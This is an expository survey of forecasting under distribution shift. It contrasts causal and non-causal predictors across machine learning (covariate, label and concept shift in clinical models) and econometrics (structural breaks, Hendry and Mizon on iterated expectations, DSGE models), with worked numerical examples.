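# Forecasting under distribution shift: causal and non-causal predictors in econometrics and machine learning

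## What changes after training, and what makes a predictor causal

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a predictive model and the data it is later applied to. Economists encountered it when their forecasts failed in the oil crises of the 1970s and again in the recession of 2008, and machine learning researchers encountered it when models that had tested well did badly at another hospital or in a later year. Both fields have asked whether a model built on the causes of an outcome predicts better after a shift than a model built on any variables that correlate with it. Their answers seem to conflict, in good part because the two fields differ in vocabulary.

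*Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy risk* tested several models that estimate the chance that a thyroid nodule is malignant from ultrasound findings and blood results. It fitted them to 432 patients from before 2019 and tested them on 429 patients from 2019 onwards. The share of malignant nodules hardly changed between the two groups, from 21.8% to 21.4%. However, the frequency of microcalcifications (tiny bright specks on the scan) and the results for thyroid-stimulating hormone each changed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the recorded shape and margins of the nodules changed by less. The paper attributes these changes in the inputs to the spread of EU-TIRADS, a European scheme for scoring thyroid ultrasound.

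Whether such a change harms the model depends on its cause, which may not be identifiable from the input averages. If the later patients simply had different nodules, a given scan may still carry the same risk as before. But if radiologists had begun to record specks they used to leave out, then "microcalcifications" in a 2020 record includes milder cases than it did in a 2015 record, and the associated risk is lower.

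### Four ways for the data to change

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution, the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome, splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is how common each pattern of inputs is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome given the inputs, which a predictive model estimates. P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(X|Y) is how common each pattern of inputs is among people with the outcome and, separately, among people without it. Each of the usual types of shift changes one factor in a pair, either P(X) and P(Y|X) or P(Y) and P(X|Y), and leaves the other fixed. The examples in the table come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

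| Type | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A model trained on younger patients meets older ones |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | A new treatment protocol changes what the same findings lead to |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | A disease is rarer at the new hospital but looks the same |
| Anti-causal-feature shift | P(X given Y) | P(Y) | A new scanner pictures the same disease differently |

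Terms vary between authors: concept shift is often "concept drift", and label shift is sometimes "prior probability shift".

The types overlap more than the table suggests, because label shift changes P(Y|X) as well. *Early prediction of anastomotic leakage within 24 h* describes a model that uses inflammatory markers to predict whether the join in the bowel will leak after colorectal cancer surgery. Leaks occurred in 9.8% of patients from 2012 to 2023 and in 2.8% of those from 2024 and 2025, with no significant drift in the main predictors. If a blood result were ten times as common in patients with a leak as in patients without one, then by Bayes' rule the odds of a leak given that result would be ten times the overall odds. The probability of a leak would be 52% at the old leak rate and 22% at the new one. A model fitted at the old rate and never adjusted would still give 52%, even if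 the result remained as common as before within each group.

The study found that calibration, the match between predicted and actual frequencies, stayed high in the later group, although pure label shift should have reduced it. That group contained only seven leaks, too few to say much about calibration either way.

If P(X) changed in the thyroid data while P(Y) stayed the same, P(X|Y) must have changed, because P(X) is the average of P(X|Y) over the outcomes, weighted by P(Y). Only later patients with known diagnoses can show whether P(Y|X) changed too. This need for new diagnoses is also why concept shift has the worst reputation. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks it as the hardest type because reweighting and similar corrections all rely on some part of the process staying the same. Different types of shift also tend to occur together. For example, a new coding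 system can change the recorded inputs and the definition of the outcome on the same day.

### Breaks, drift and bad luck

In econometrics, a structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data. A location shift is a structural break that moves the mean of a variable or of a long-run relation between variables.

One of these terms can apply to more than one kind of shift in the table. Suppose that Y = a + bX + noise, with b positive. If the mean of X rises by 3, the mean of Y rises by 3b while P(Y|X) stays the same. This is both a location shift in Y and a covariate shift, and a forecaster who observes X and knows a and b can still forecast Y as accurately as before. If instead the intercept a rises by 3b, the mean of Y also rises by 3b, but forecasts from the old equation are too low by 3b on average.

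A surprising outcome can occur without any change in the distribution. The Oxford Martin School explains this with dice. With fair dice, three sixes in a row come up once in 216 tries on average and ten in a row about once in 60 million, and anyone can calculate both figures beforehand. If a cheat has rigged the dice with a magnet, the probabilities have changed and those calculations no longer apply. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon call ordinary chance variation "intrinsic unpredictability", a rare extreme draw "instance unpredictability", and an unforeseen change of distribution "extrinsic unpredictability".

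Later observations help distinguish a rare draw from a shift in the mean. For any distribution with a finite mean and variance, the probability of a draw at least s standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/s² (Chebyshev's inequality). A draw at least ten standard deviations out therefore has a probability of at most 1 in 100, and two independent ones in succession have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. After a large location shift, values that far from the old mean keep occurring because they are ordinary draws around the new mean.

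The first batch after an abrupt shift looks the same whether the shift is temporary or lasting. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for detecting shifts in health data, says developers can treat an isolated abrupt shift as an outlier and discard the batch. This is reasonable for historical data, where later batches show whether the data returned to normal, but those batches aren't available when the shift first appears.

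Gradual drift has no single change date to detect. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, simulated drift and a break together by changing their model's coefficients slightly in each of 15 periods and shifting all of them abruptly at the eighth. Their real data, hospital records for predicting suicide attempts, span both a switch of diagnostic coding systems and the COVID-19 pandemic. The line between drift and a break is not sharp in practice, since a guideline published on one day produces gradual drift if clinics adopt it one by one.

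### Causes, effects and interventions

The types of shift are defined without reference to causes, so they can lead analysts to the wrong remedy. Butler and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. The inputs have a different distribution there, so analysts reweight the training patients to resemble the new ones, which is the standard correction for covariate shift. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors that give different readings for the same patient. The analysts needed to recalibrate the measurements, but they could only see this by knowing how the readings were produced.

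A structural causal model is a way of writing this down. It has one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of each other. Butler and colleagues use lung cancer as an example. Without the confounders they mention, such as age and occupation, the graph is smoking → lung cancer → weight loss, and the equations are:

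- Smoking: S = N₁
- Lung cancer: Y = f(S, N₂)
- Weight loss: W = g(Y, N₃)

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to what it affects. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. For example, if there is no arrow from smoking to weight loss, knowing whether a person smokes doesn't help predict their weight once we know whether they have cancer.

The mechanism of a variable is the rule that produces it from its direct causes and noise. For cancer, this is f together with N₂, or, in terms of probability, P(Y|S). An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. A high-calorie diet replaces the equation for W, so the patient gains weight but still has cancer. A campaign that gets people to quit smoking replaces the equation for S, which lowers cancer rates through f. Correlations alone do not show this asymmetry, because weight loss and cancer each predict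 the other.

Smoking is a direct cause of the outcome, and a model that uses only direct causes is a causal predictor. Weight loss is an anti-causal feature, meaning that the outcome causes it. A model that uses every available input, here both smoking and weight loss, is an all-features predictor.

Suppose that the health service extends lung cancer screening to more age groups and to people who have never smoked. Doctors find tumours earlier, and fewer newly diagnosed patients have lost weight. Butler and colleagues draw this as a single arrow from the screening policy to weight loss, so that g changes and f does not. The drawing is debatable, because if Y stands for *diagnosed* cancer, wider screening surely also changes who gets a diagnosis, and a second arrow should run from the policy to Y. The case for causal predictors depends on f staying the same when other parts of the system change,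 so it matters which variables the arrows from outside point to.

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) connected the direction of the causal arrows with the types of shift. They assume that the mechanism, P(effect|cause), contains no information about P(cause), so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Where the inputs cause the outcome, a change in P(X) should therefore not change P(Y|X), which is covariate shift. They warn that a model fitted to limited data may still predict badly where it had few cases. Where the outcome causes the inputs, the mechanism is P(X|Y). In their handwriting example, the intention to write a 7 produces the image. Label shift is the natural change here, and P(Y|X) changes with P(Y), as it did for the bowel leaks.

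A lot of diagnosis infers a cause from its effects. Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, predict infection from blood measurements that the infection has altered. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that if every input is an effect of the outcome, none of the inputs is a cause of it, so the advice to predict from causes alone leaves no usable predictors. Hidden common causes of X and Y are a further complication, because a change in their distribution can change P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) all at once, even when the mechanisms that produce X and Y stay the same.

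### Two meanings of "non-causal"

In machine learning, a non-causal predictor is usually one that uses effects of the outcome or proxies for it. Researchers value these inputs because a symptom is often the best evidence available, but they worry that its link to the outcome may not hold in new settings. Butler and colleagues describe skin-cancer classifiers that pick up the marks clinicians draw around suspicious lesions. The marks correlate with malignancy, but marking habits differ between clinics.

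Someone forecasting next quarter's national output cannot use the effects of that output as predictors, because they have not happened yet. (Butler and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where prediction from effects works for diagnosis but not for prognosis.) The forecaster has only the information set, which is everything observable up to the moment of the forecast, including past values of the series itself. So econometricians must mean something other than prediction from effects when they call a model "non-causal". Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, describe non-causal models as models "without any relevant variables", and such models typically use only the outcome's own recent values. They can still be informative, because a variable's past may capture the influence of causes that the forecaster never identified, as Hendry (2008) observes in *The Econometrics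 of Macroeconomic Forecasting*.

The barest version forecasts that the next value will equal the latest one. No rule does better on average squared error if the series is a random walk:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where εₜ is a new shock with mean zero that nothing in the information set helps to predict. Hendry's illustration is share prices, whose changes may be unpredictable although yesterday's price is a good guide to the level of today's. Forecasters also apply the rule to series that are not random walks, and this is where the label gets slippery. In a random walk the previous value really does enter the equation for the next one, so the rule is a causal predictor. Where the previous value has no place in the true process, the identical rule is non-causal.

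Much of the apparent disagreement between the fields arises because they consider different non-causal predictors, so both can be right. Machine learning papers warn that non-causal predictors such as ink marks and symptoms break down under distribution shift. Econometric papers show that non-causal forecasts can beat causal ones after a structural break when they use last month's figure for the outcome itself, which already reflects the break. The econometric remedy requires the outcome to be known quickly. That isn't possible for a model that predicts suicide attempts over the coming year, because each outcome takes a year to observe.

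### Keeping score

The two fields also tend to measure different failures. Let e be the forecast error, the outcome minus the forecast. Bias is the average error, E[e], and the error variance is the spread of the errors around that average. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) combines them:

MSFE = E[e²] = Var(e) + (E[e])²

A forecast with a bias of 2 and an error variance of 1 has an MSFE of 2² + 1 = 5. An unbiased forecast with an error variance of 4 has a lower MSFE, 4, even though its errors vary more. A known weakness of the MSFE, which Hendry stresses, is that its ranking of methods can change when one scores growth rates instead of levels, for forecasts several steps ahead in systems of several variables.

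Clinical studies, including that of Xiong and colleagues, often report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their level. In the bowel-leak calculation, every patient's odds should fall to about a quarter of their old value, but the unadjusted model's AUC would stay the same. A clinical model can therefore look stable over the years despite an error in the level of its predictions that would ruin an economic forecast.

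These definitions leave open which predictor stays accurate after a given kind of change: the one built on causes, the one that also uses effects and proxies, or the one that follows the outcome's own recent past. They also leave open whether the information set ever contains enough to foresee the change.

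## Conditional expectations when the distribution changes

The conditional expectation of an outcome, E[y|I], is its average over all cases that share the forecaster's information I. Forecasters use models to estimate it, and three standard theorems justify doing so. Hendry and Mizon accept these theorems when the distribution stays the same, but argue that they fail once it shifts. Their argument that forecasts become biased is sound, but what they say about the third theorem, the law of iterated expectations, is wrong as stated, and only a weaker version is valid.

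### The theorems for a fixed distribution

Suppose that someone forecasts y with a number g computed from I. Given that information, the MSFE again splits into variance and squared bias:

E[(y − g)² | I] = Var(y | I) + (E[y | I] − g)²

The choice of g affects only the second term, which is zero when g equals E[y|I]. So the conditional expectation is unbiased and has the lowest MSFE of any forecast that uses the same information.

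A forecaster with less information loses accuracy but stays unbiased. Hendry (2017) briefly proves this theorem in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*. Let y = f(I) + ν, where ν has mean zero given I. A second forecaster sees only J, a part of I, and forecasts g(J) = E[f(I)|J]. Since ν has mean zero given I, it also has mean zero given J, and so does the error y − g(J). The variance of the error rises by the variance of f(I) − g(J). For example, let y = a + b + ν, where the three terms are independent with mean zero, and b and ν each have variance 1. The MSFE is 1 for a forecaster who knows a and b and 2 for one who knows only a, but both forecasts are unbiased.

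The law of iterated expectations concerns averages of averages:

E[E[y | z]] = E[y]

If a shop sells 40 umbrellas on an average wet day and 10 on an average dry day, and one day in three is wet, it sells 20 a day on average. Economists apply this rule, the law of iterated expectations, across time. The forecast of next week's price that I expect to make tomorrow equals the one I make today. This lets them solve models in which households and firms plan far ahead, because it reduces a chain of future expectations to one.

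### Three kinds of unpredictability

Hendry and Mizon also define intrinsic, instance and extrinsic unpredictability formally. A variable ε with distribution D is intrinsically unpredictable with respect to information I if D(ε|I) = D(ε), so that knowing I doesn't change the probability of any outcome. Instance unpredictability requires only that the distribution be fat-tailed. Extrinsic unpredictability means that the distribution changes at some dates (Dₜ₊₁ ≠ Dₜ) and that these changes are themselves intrinsically unpredictable.

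The first and third definitions depend on what the forecaster knows, and a change that surprises one person may not surprise another. Hendry and Mizon (2010), in *On the Mathematical Basis of Inter-temporal Optimization*, address this by calling a change "unanticipated" only if the vast majority of people miss it. They note that someone will always claim to have foreseen a crisis, and that some of these people also predict crises that never happen.

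Whether a forecaster faces instance or extrinsic unpredictability depends partly on whether she is forecasting a variable's growth rate or its level. Hendry and Mizon cite Robert Barro's count of 84 falls of more than 10% in consumption per head, most of them due to war, in 21 countries over about 150 years. If such a fall doesn't quickly reverse, it is an extreme draw in the growth rate (instance unpredictability) and a location shift in the level (extrinsic unpredictability).

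When nobody can predict changes in share prices, many economists conclude that the market already uses all the available information. Hendry and Mizon object that unforeseen shifts would make price changes unpredictable even in a market that used its information badly.

### Three dates for every expectation

The notation E[yₜ₊₁|Iₜ] shows the dates of the variable and the information, but not the date of the distribution used to compute the average. Hendry and Mizon add this date as a subscript on E, so Eₜ[yₜ₊₁|Iₜ] is the average of tomorrow's outcome under today's distribution, and Eₜ₊₁[yₜ₊₁|Iₜ] is its average under tomorrow's. Both are conditional on the same information, Iₜ.

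Their proof of bias takes a series of independent draws whose mean at date t is μₜ. Then

Eₜ[yₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = μₜ

Eₜ₊₁[yₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = μₜ₊₁

The outcome comes from tomorrow's distribution, so a forecaster who uses today's is wrong by μₜ₊₁ − μₜ on average. In textbooks, the claim that the forecast error v averages zero is usually derived by taking expectations of both sides of yₜ₊₁ = E[yₜ₊₁|Iₜ] + vₜ₊₁, without specifying which distribution they use. These expectations are taken under today's distribution, so the derivation shows only that v averages zero under that distribution.

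If the draws have variance σ², the MSFE of the old expectation is σ² + (μₜ₊₁ − μₜ)², which other forecasts can now beat. Suppose the mean rises by 2 and σ² is 1, so the old expectation has an MSFE of 5. Adding 1 to the forecast lowers the MSFE to 2, while subtracting 1 raises it to 10. In general, an adjustment helps if it has the same sign as the shift and is less than twice the shift's size. No one knows the sign before the break, so forecasters can't use this rule to beat the conditional expectation in advance. After the break, they can infer the sign from recent forecast errors, which is how intercept correction works.

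The same dating explains why a forecaster who does not know that a shift is coming can make badly biased forecasts, even though the second theorem implies that missing relevant information should reduce accuracy without causing bias. Hendry and Mizon argue that the theorem concerns errors averaged under one distribution, and after a shift the outcomes come from a different one.

The first theorem still holds, so Eₜ₊₁[yₜ₊₁|Iₜ] is unbiased and has the lowest MSFE. But no one can compute it at date t without knowing the distribution at t+1, as Hendry and Mizon acknowledge when they call it the "crystal-ball" predictor.

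### Iterated expectations across a break

For two dates and one unchanging distribution, the law of iterated expectations has a short proof. Let f(yₜ₊₁|yₜ) be the conditional distribution of tomorrow's value and p(yₜ) the distribution of today's. Their product is the joint distribution of the pair, and averaging yₜ₊₁ over the joint distribution gives its ordinary mean. Now suppose that the distribution shifts between the dates. The inner expectation uses the new conditional distribution, fₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁|yₜ), and the outer one uses the old pₜ(yₜ). Hendry and Mizon point out that fₜ₊₁ × pₜ differs from fₜ₊₁ × pₜ₊₁, the joint distribution under the new regime, and conclude that

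Eₜ[Eₜ₊₁[yₜ₊₁ | yₜ]] ≠ Eₜ₊₁[yₜ₊₁]

A small example makes it possible to check this. Up to date t, a series follows yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance 0.25. The long-run mean m satisfies m = 0.5m, so it is 0. From date t+1 the equation gains an intercept of 1:

yₜ₊₁ = 1 + 0.5yₜ + εₜ₊₁

The long-run mean now satisfies m = 1 + 0.5m, so it is 2. The left side of the inequality is the new conditional mean, 1 + 0.5yₜ, averaged over the old distribution of yₜ. That distribution has mean 0, so the left side is 1. If the right side is the new long-run mean, 2, the law appears to fail.

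The mean of yₜ₊₁ is 1, not 2, because the series was near 0 when the break came and covers only half the remaining distance to 2 each period. The mean then rises to 1.5 and 1.75 over the next two periods. The joint distribution of (yₜ, yₜ₊₁) is fₜ₊₁ × pₜ, because yₜ comes from the old regime and yₜ₊₁ follows from it by the new equation. Under this distribution the law of iterated expectations holds, and both sides equal 1. The product fₜ₊₁ × pₜ₊₁ would be the joint distribution only if yₜ had already come from the new regime.

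| Distribution of yₜ | Equation for yₜ₊₁ | Mean of yₜ₊₁ | Whose figure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0 | A forecaster who does not know of the break |
| Old | New | 1 | The actual average just after the break |
| New | New | 2 | The average long after the break |

The law of iterated expectations requires a joint distribution for the two dates, but the distributions at each date can differ. When Hendry and Mizon (2010) derive the bias of forecasts from an autoregression like this one, they give the mean just after the break correctly and stress that it equals neither the old long-run mean nor the new one. But when they turn to the law, they put the new long-run mean on the right-hand side instead. In their other example, with independent draws, they find that tomorrow's conditional mean is μₜ₊₁ but then mistakenly average μₜ. Since μₜ₊₁ is a constant, its average is μₜ₊₁, so the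 law holds there too.

A later version avoids the problem. Hendry (2018), in *Deciding between alternative approaches in macroeconomics*, puts the old distribution in both expectations on the left:

Eₜ[Eₜ[yₜ₊₁ | yₜ]] ≠ Eₜ₊₁[yₜ₊₁]

In the example, the inequality holds because a forecaster who doesn't know the new equation expects 0 on average, while the outcome averages 1. This restates the earlier result about bias and doesn't show that the law fails. Because the two equations differ only in the intercept, forecasts from the old equation are too low by 1 on average in every later period, even with up-to-date values of y. The MSFE rises from 0.25 to 1.25 and stays there.

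Dating the distribution is more useful for interpreting revisions to forecasts. Hendry and Mizon split the revision between one date and the next into two parts:

Eₜ₊₁[yₜ₊₁ | yₜ] − Eₜ[yₜ₊₁ | yₜ₋₁] = νₜ + (μₜ₊₁ − μₜ)

The first part, νₜ, is the news from learning yₜ, and it averages zero. The second is the change in the mean. In the autoregression, the original forecast of yₜ₊₁ was 0.25yₜ₋₁ and the revised one is 1 + 0.5yₜ. The difference is 0.5εₜ + 1, so the second part is the change in the intercept, 1, rather than the change in the long-run mean, 2. Much of the economics literature treats the whole revision as news. The formula also assumes that the forecaster learns the new distribution after one period. In practice she has to estimate both means, and the distribution may shift again before she has finished.

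### Giving breaks a probability

If the law requires a single joint distribution, a forecaster can try to supply one that includes the breaks. In Bayesian terms, she needs a prior, here a probability distribution over the timing and size of future breaks. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) treat each past regime's parameters as draws from a common "meta" distribution. Their forecasts allow for another break, after which the new parameters come from the same distribution. Regime-switching models assume that the economy moves among a few regimes, such as expansion and recession, with fixed probabilities of switching between them. These models can therefore allow for a return to a familiar regime but not the arrival of a new one.

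Suppose, in the same autoregression, that the forecaster gives a 5% probability to the intercept jumping from 0 to 1 at date t+1 and that no other break is possible. Her average forecast before the jump is 0.05. If she has the probability right, her forecasts are unbiased across many histories, with and without breaks. When the jump happens, her forecast is still too low by 0.95 on average. If she thought jumps of +1 and −1 were equally likely, with the same total probability of 5%, her average forecast would be 0 and only her forecast variance would increase, from 0.25 to 0.30. A prior of this kind helps more with setting accurate forecast intervals than with predicting the break.

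She gains more after the break. Suppose each outcome exceeds the old equation's forecast by exactly 1. By Bayes' rule, each such observation multiplies the odds of a break by e², about 7.4. Her probability that the intercept has jumped rises from 5% to 28%, then 74%, then over 95%. She recovers within a few periods because her prior already included a jump of the right size.

Hendry argued that no one can form such priors in a changing world "absent a falsely assumed crystal ball", and that a prior which leaves out breaks leads to bad macroeconomics. Gelman (2012), in *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics*, replied that Hendry was singling out priors while accepting other assumptions, such as the likelihood function and additivity. He also thought it silly to call priors unhelpful in a changing world when Bayesian time series models exist. In the post's comments, one reader defended Hendry,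 arguing that for any prior, some break would make the forecasts completely wrong. Another pointed to Bayesian nonparametric methods, which do not fix the number of breaks in advance, and was told that these make assumptions too.

Hendry's point about priors without breaks is correct, but it doesn't apply to priors that include them. The reader's argument is also correct, but it applies to any forecasting rule, Bayesian or not, since some sequence of breaks will make each one fail. In practice, a forecaster can estimate a prior from past breaks only if there are enough of them and they are similar enough to future ones. *Economic models and the financial crisis*, a newspaper column about Hendry and Mizon's work, describes at least four phases of British unemployment over 150 years: fluctuation around 4% before 1914, mass unemployment between the wars, low unemployment after the second world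 war, and a return to high rates after the oil shocks. That gives three breaks from which to estimate the frequency and size of breaks. Hendry uses a much finer criterion and counts eleven shifts in British unemployment. A prior fitted to eleven shifts would imply more frequent breaks than one fitted to three, and the forecaster has to choose between them before she has much data to guide the choice.

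### Rational expectations and general-equilibrium models

Under the rational expectations hypothesis, people's expectations are the conditional expectations implied by the economist's model. Most dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which many central banks use, assume rational expectations. They derive the path of the whole economy from the decisions of households and firms that plan ahead and face random shocks.

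Hendry's objection predates the dispute about iterated expectations. In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (2000), Hendry argued that people cannot know how every piece of information enters the distribution at every date, so sensible people would use forecasting rules that are robust to shifts. By 2018 he was arguing that DSGE models have a "double flaw" because they misdescribe how people behave and derive the consequences with mathematics that is invalid when distributions shift. Hendry and Mizon had already called the models "intrinsically non-structural". They define a structural model as one whose parameters stay the same when the sample grows, when policy changes and when the modeller adds information.

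The mathematical half of this charge is too strong. The agents in a DSGE model use one joint distribution over all future dates, and the law of iterated expectations holds within that distribution whatever happens in the real economy. The derivation is therefore valid even if the agents' beliefs are badly wrong or no real people form expectations this way. The dispute is about how actual people form expectations, which is an empirical question.

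Hendry and Mizon point out that if expectations were rational in the required sense, forecasts would be back on track one period after a break. As counterevidence, they cite Stephen Nickell's finding that consensus forecasts of exchange rates were systematically wrong by a large margin over a long period. They also note that almost no oil price forecast for 2008 included either the high near $147 a barrel or the later fall below $40. The exchange rate evidence is stronger, because a single unexpected change can surprise any forecaster. Still, even repeated errors in one direction don't prove irrationality. The Bayesian in the example used her information perfectly and was too low by 0.95, 0.72 and 0.26 in successive periods while she learned. The assumption that forecasters know the new distribution after a single period looks implausible, and a model can drop it without dropping rationality.

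The forecast failures around 2008 don't show that rational expectations were specifically to blame. The Bank of England's DSGE model, BEQEM, broke down in the financial crisis, and the Bank replaced it with another, COMPASS. According to Hendry, the Bank's economists showed that COMPASS failed to describe data that were available before they built it. But he also shows that a plain autoregression for American output, which contains no households, firms or rational expectations, went wrong in the same recession.

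Hendry and Mizon summarised their case for a wider audience in the column *Why DSGEs crash during crises*. The economist Tony Yates responded in *[nerdy] Reply to Hendry and Mizon* that the criticism applies to DSGE models with fixed parameters and fixed variances, and that lay readers might wrongly take it as catastrophic for the whole approach. Yates had helped to build an alternative with Giraitis, Kapetanios and colleagues. Their paper, *Estimating time-varying DSGE models using minimum distance methods*, let the parameters of such a model change over time, estimated them from American data on seven variables, and found that many changed substantially. This answers the complaint that DSGE models cannot represent change, but it also supports Hendry and Mizon's view that the fixed parameters were never structural. Estimating how the parameters moved in the past is also not enough to know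 how they will move next.

Other economists drop the assumption that no one ever thinks about breaks and put them inside the model, where agents can take them into account. In Cogley and Jovanovic's (2020) *Structural Breaks in an Endogenous Growth Model*, people respond to the uncertainty about parameters that breaks create. Critics in the tradition of Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable risk from "true uncertainty", would say that this doesn't go far enough. Frydman uses Knight's distinction to argue that some change has no probability that anyone could calculate beforehand. *Change and Rationality in Macroeconomics and Finance* makes the related criticism that, under rational expectations, people can anticipate today exactly how they will understand the economy at every other time. That criticism also applies to a model with a list of possible regimes and known probabilities,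 because the agents still know the list.

Rational expectations can also be defended by comparison with the alternatives. Any model in which people plan ahead has to assume something about what they expect, and the other assumptions have faults too. If people simply extrapolate, for instance, they may never notice a policy change announced in advance. Hendry prefers to keep the theory but stop imposing it. As the Oxford Martin School (2014) describes it, the economist embeds the theoretical model in a much broader one, which also allows for past unanticipated shifts and other influences, and uses the data to find what the theory left out. This can correct a model's account of the past, but Hendry concedes that it offers no guarantee against the next shift.

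## Why a causal model can forecast worse after a break

In the 1960s and 1970s, economists compared large econometric models with "no-change" forecasts, which repeat the latest figure. The models did badly, as Hendry and Clements (2001) recount in *Economic Forecasting*, although one would expect a model built on the causes of an outcome to do better. A British survey of 1989 found better results for the models, but published forecasts often include the forecasters' own adjustments.

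In Hendry's analysis, whether causal variables provably forecast best depends on whether the model matches the mechanism and whether the mechanism changes.

### Three cases

When the model exactly matches the mechanism that produces the outcome, causal variables give the best forecasts. No further variable can improve the forecast, and replacing a cause with a proxy makes it less accurate but not biased, like any other loss of information under a fixed distribution. Hendry extends this result to a mechanism that changes, but only by assuming that the model changes at the same moment. A real forecaster would have to foresee the change to meet that assumption.

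Suppose the model is wrong but the process is stationary, meaning that its means, variances and correlations stay the same over time. Leaving out a cause doesn't bias the forecasts, because the model's intercept absorbs the missing cause's average effect. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) conclude in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that even a badly specified model of a stationary process will forecast about as well as it fitted the past.

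Causal information generally improves forecasts in a stationary world, but so does non-causal information that predicts the outcome. In the earlier example y = a + b + ν, a forecaster who knew only a, which is a cause of y, had an MSFE of 2. A non-causal index that measures a + b with an error variance of 0.1 would give an MSFE of about 1.1. Hendry notes that non-causal variables can help in this way by standing in for omitted causes.

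If the model is wrong and the process also changes, nobody can prove in general that causal variables will forecast better than non-causal ones. A model counts as wrong here even if it matched the mechanism perfectly until the break. Hendry's argument is a counterexample, so it refutes a general theorem but doesn't establish how often causal models forecast worse.

### The exchange-rate example

In Hendry's example, national output Y depends on last period's exchange rate E until date T₁, and on last period's interest rate R afterwards:

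Yₜ = αEₜ₋₁ + εₜ  (up to T₁)

Yₜ = βRₜ₋₁ + υₜ  (after T₁)

E and R are independent random walks, and ε and υ are noise. Hendry suggests the collapse of Bretton Woods, the post-war system of fixed exchange rates, as a possible real-world example.

The forecaster doesn't know the switch has happened, so she regresses Y on both variables using all T observations. Because E and R are independent, their products roughly average out, and we can work out each coefficient separately. The least-squares coefficient on E is then about the sum of Eₜ₋₁Yₜ divided by the sum of E²ₜ₋₁. Before the break, Eₜ₋₁Yₜ averages αE²ₜ₋₁. After the break, Y doesn't depend on E, so these products add about zero to the numerator while the squares keep adding to the denominator. The coefficient is therefore about α times the share of the sum of squares that comes from before the break.

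For a random walk that starts at zero, the expected square grows in proportion to the time elapsed. The expected sum of squares up to T₁ is thus proportional to 0 + 1 + … + (T₁ − 1) = T₁(T₁ − 1)/2, and the sum up to T has the same form. Their ratio is

K = T₁(T₁ − 1) / [T(T − 1)]

The regression gives E a coefficient of about Kα. The same reasoning gives R a coefficient of about (1 − K)β, because R matters only after the break. The forecast is

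KαE + (1 − K)βR = βR + K(αE − βR)

The true relation now gives βR, so the last term is the forecast error. With 100 observations and a break after the 80th, K is 6,320/9,900, or about 0.64. If the old relation gives an output of 120 and the new one gives 100, the forecast is 112.8, which is 12.8 too high. If the gap between the two relations stayed at 20, the error would shrink slowly, to 8.9 after 40 post-break observations and 5.0 after 80.

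"Same as last period" does better. Once two observations have come from the new relation, the change in output is

Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁ = β(Rₜ₋₁ − Rₜ₋₂) + υₜ − υₜ₋₁

which averages zero. The no-change forecast has no average bias, even though last period's output is not a cause of this period's.

This advantage begins only after the break. In the first period under the new relation, both methods still forecast about 120, and Hendry notes that either could do worse. Hendry and Clements argue that possible future breaks are not a reason to reject causal models, since a break that follows the forecast is, on average, equally harmful to all the models they compare.

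### How much the example proves

Hendry's comparison of biases uses two different kinds of average. The regression's error of 12.8 is an average given the current values of E and R, whereas the no-change forecast's error of zero is an average over all possible histories. If both random walks start at zero, the regression's error also averages zero over all histories, because a gap of −20 is then as likely as a gap of +20. Given the latest data, the no-change forecast is biased too, as Hendry acknowledges, because an unusually high figure last period probably contains a shock that will not recur.

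The MSFE is a fairer test because it accounts for the size of the errors. Let σ² be the variance of the noise υ and s² the variance of the change in output due to the interest rate. The regression's MSFE is about σ² + 12.8², and the no-change forecast's is 2σ² + s². The table also includes a regression on the interest rate alone, using only the 20 post-break observations. If the interest rate has stayed near its current level, estimating that one coefficient adds roughly σ²/20 to the MSFE.

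| Noise and interest-rate effect | Regression on both, all data | No change | Interest rate only, post-break data |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 5, s = 5 | 188 | 75 | 26 |
| σ = 10, s = 10 | 263 | 300 | 105 |

The no-change forecast has a lower MSFE than the full-sample regression in the first comparison but a higher one in the second, so Hendry's result on bias doesn't always hold for the MSFE. The refitted causal model has a much lower MSFE than either. But to fit it, the forecaster has to know when the break happened and that the interest rate is now the cause.

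Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) study this problem in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, and warn that forecasters usually estimate both the date and the size of a break poorly. They also find that a forecaster who knows the date may still do better to keep some older data. Take a single, normally distributed input with mean zero and variance 1, noise of variance 1, and a slope that changes by d at the break. Their formula becomes

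MSFE = 1 + d² × n₁(n₁ + 2) / [n(n + 2)] + 1/(n − 2)

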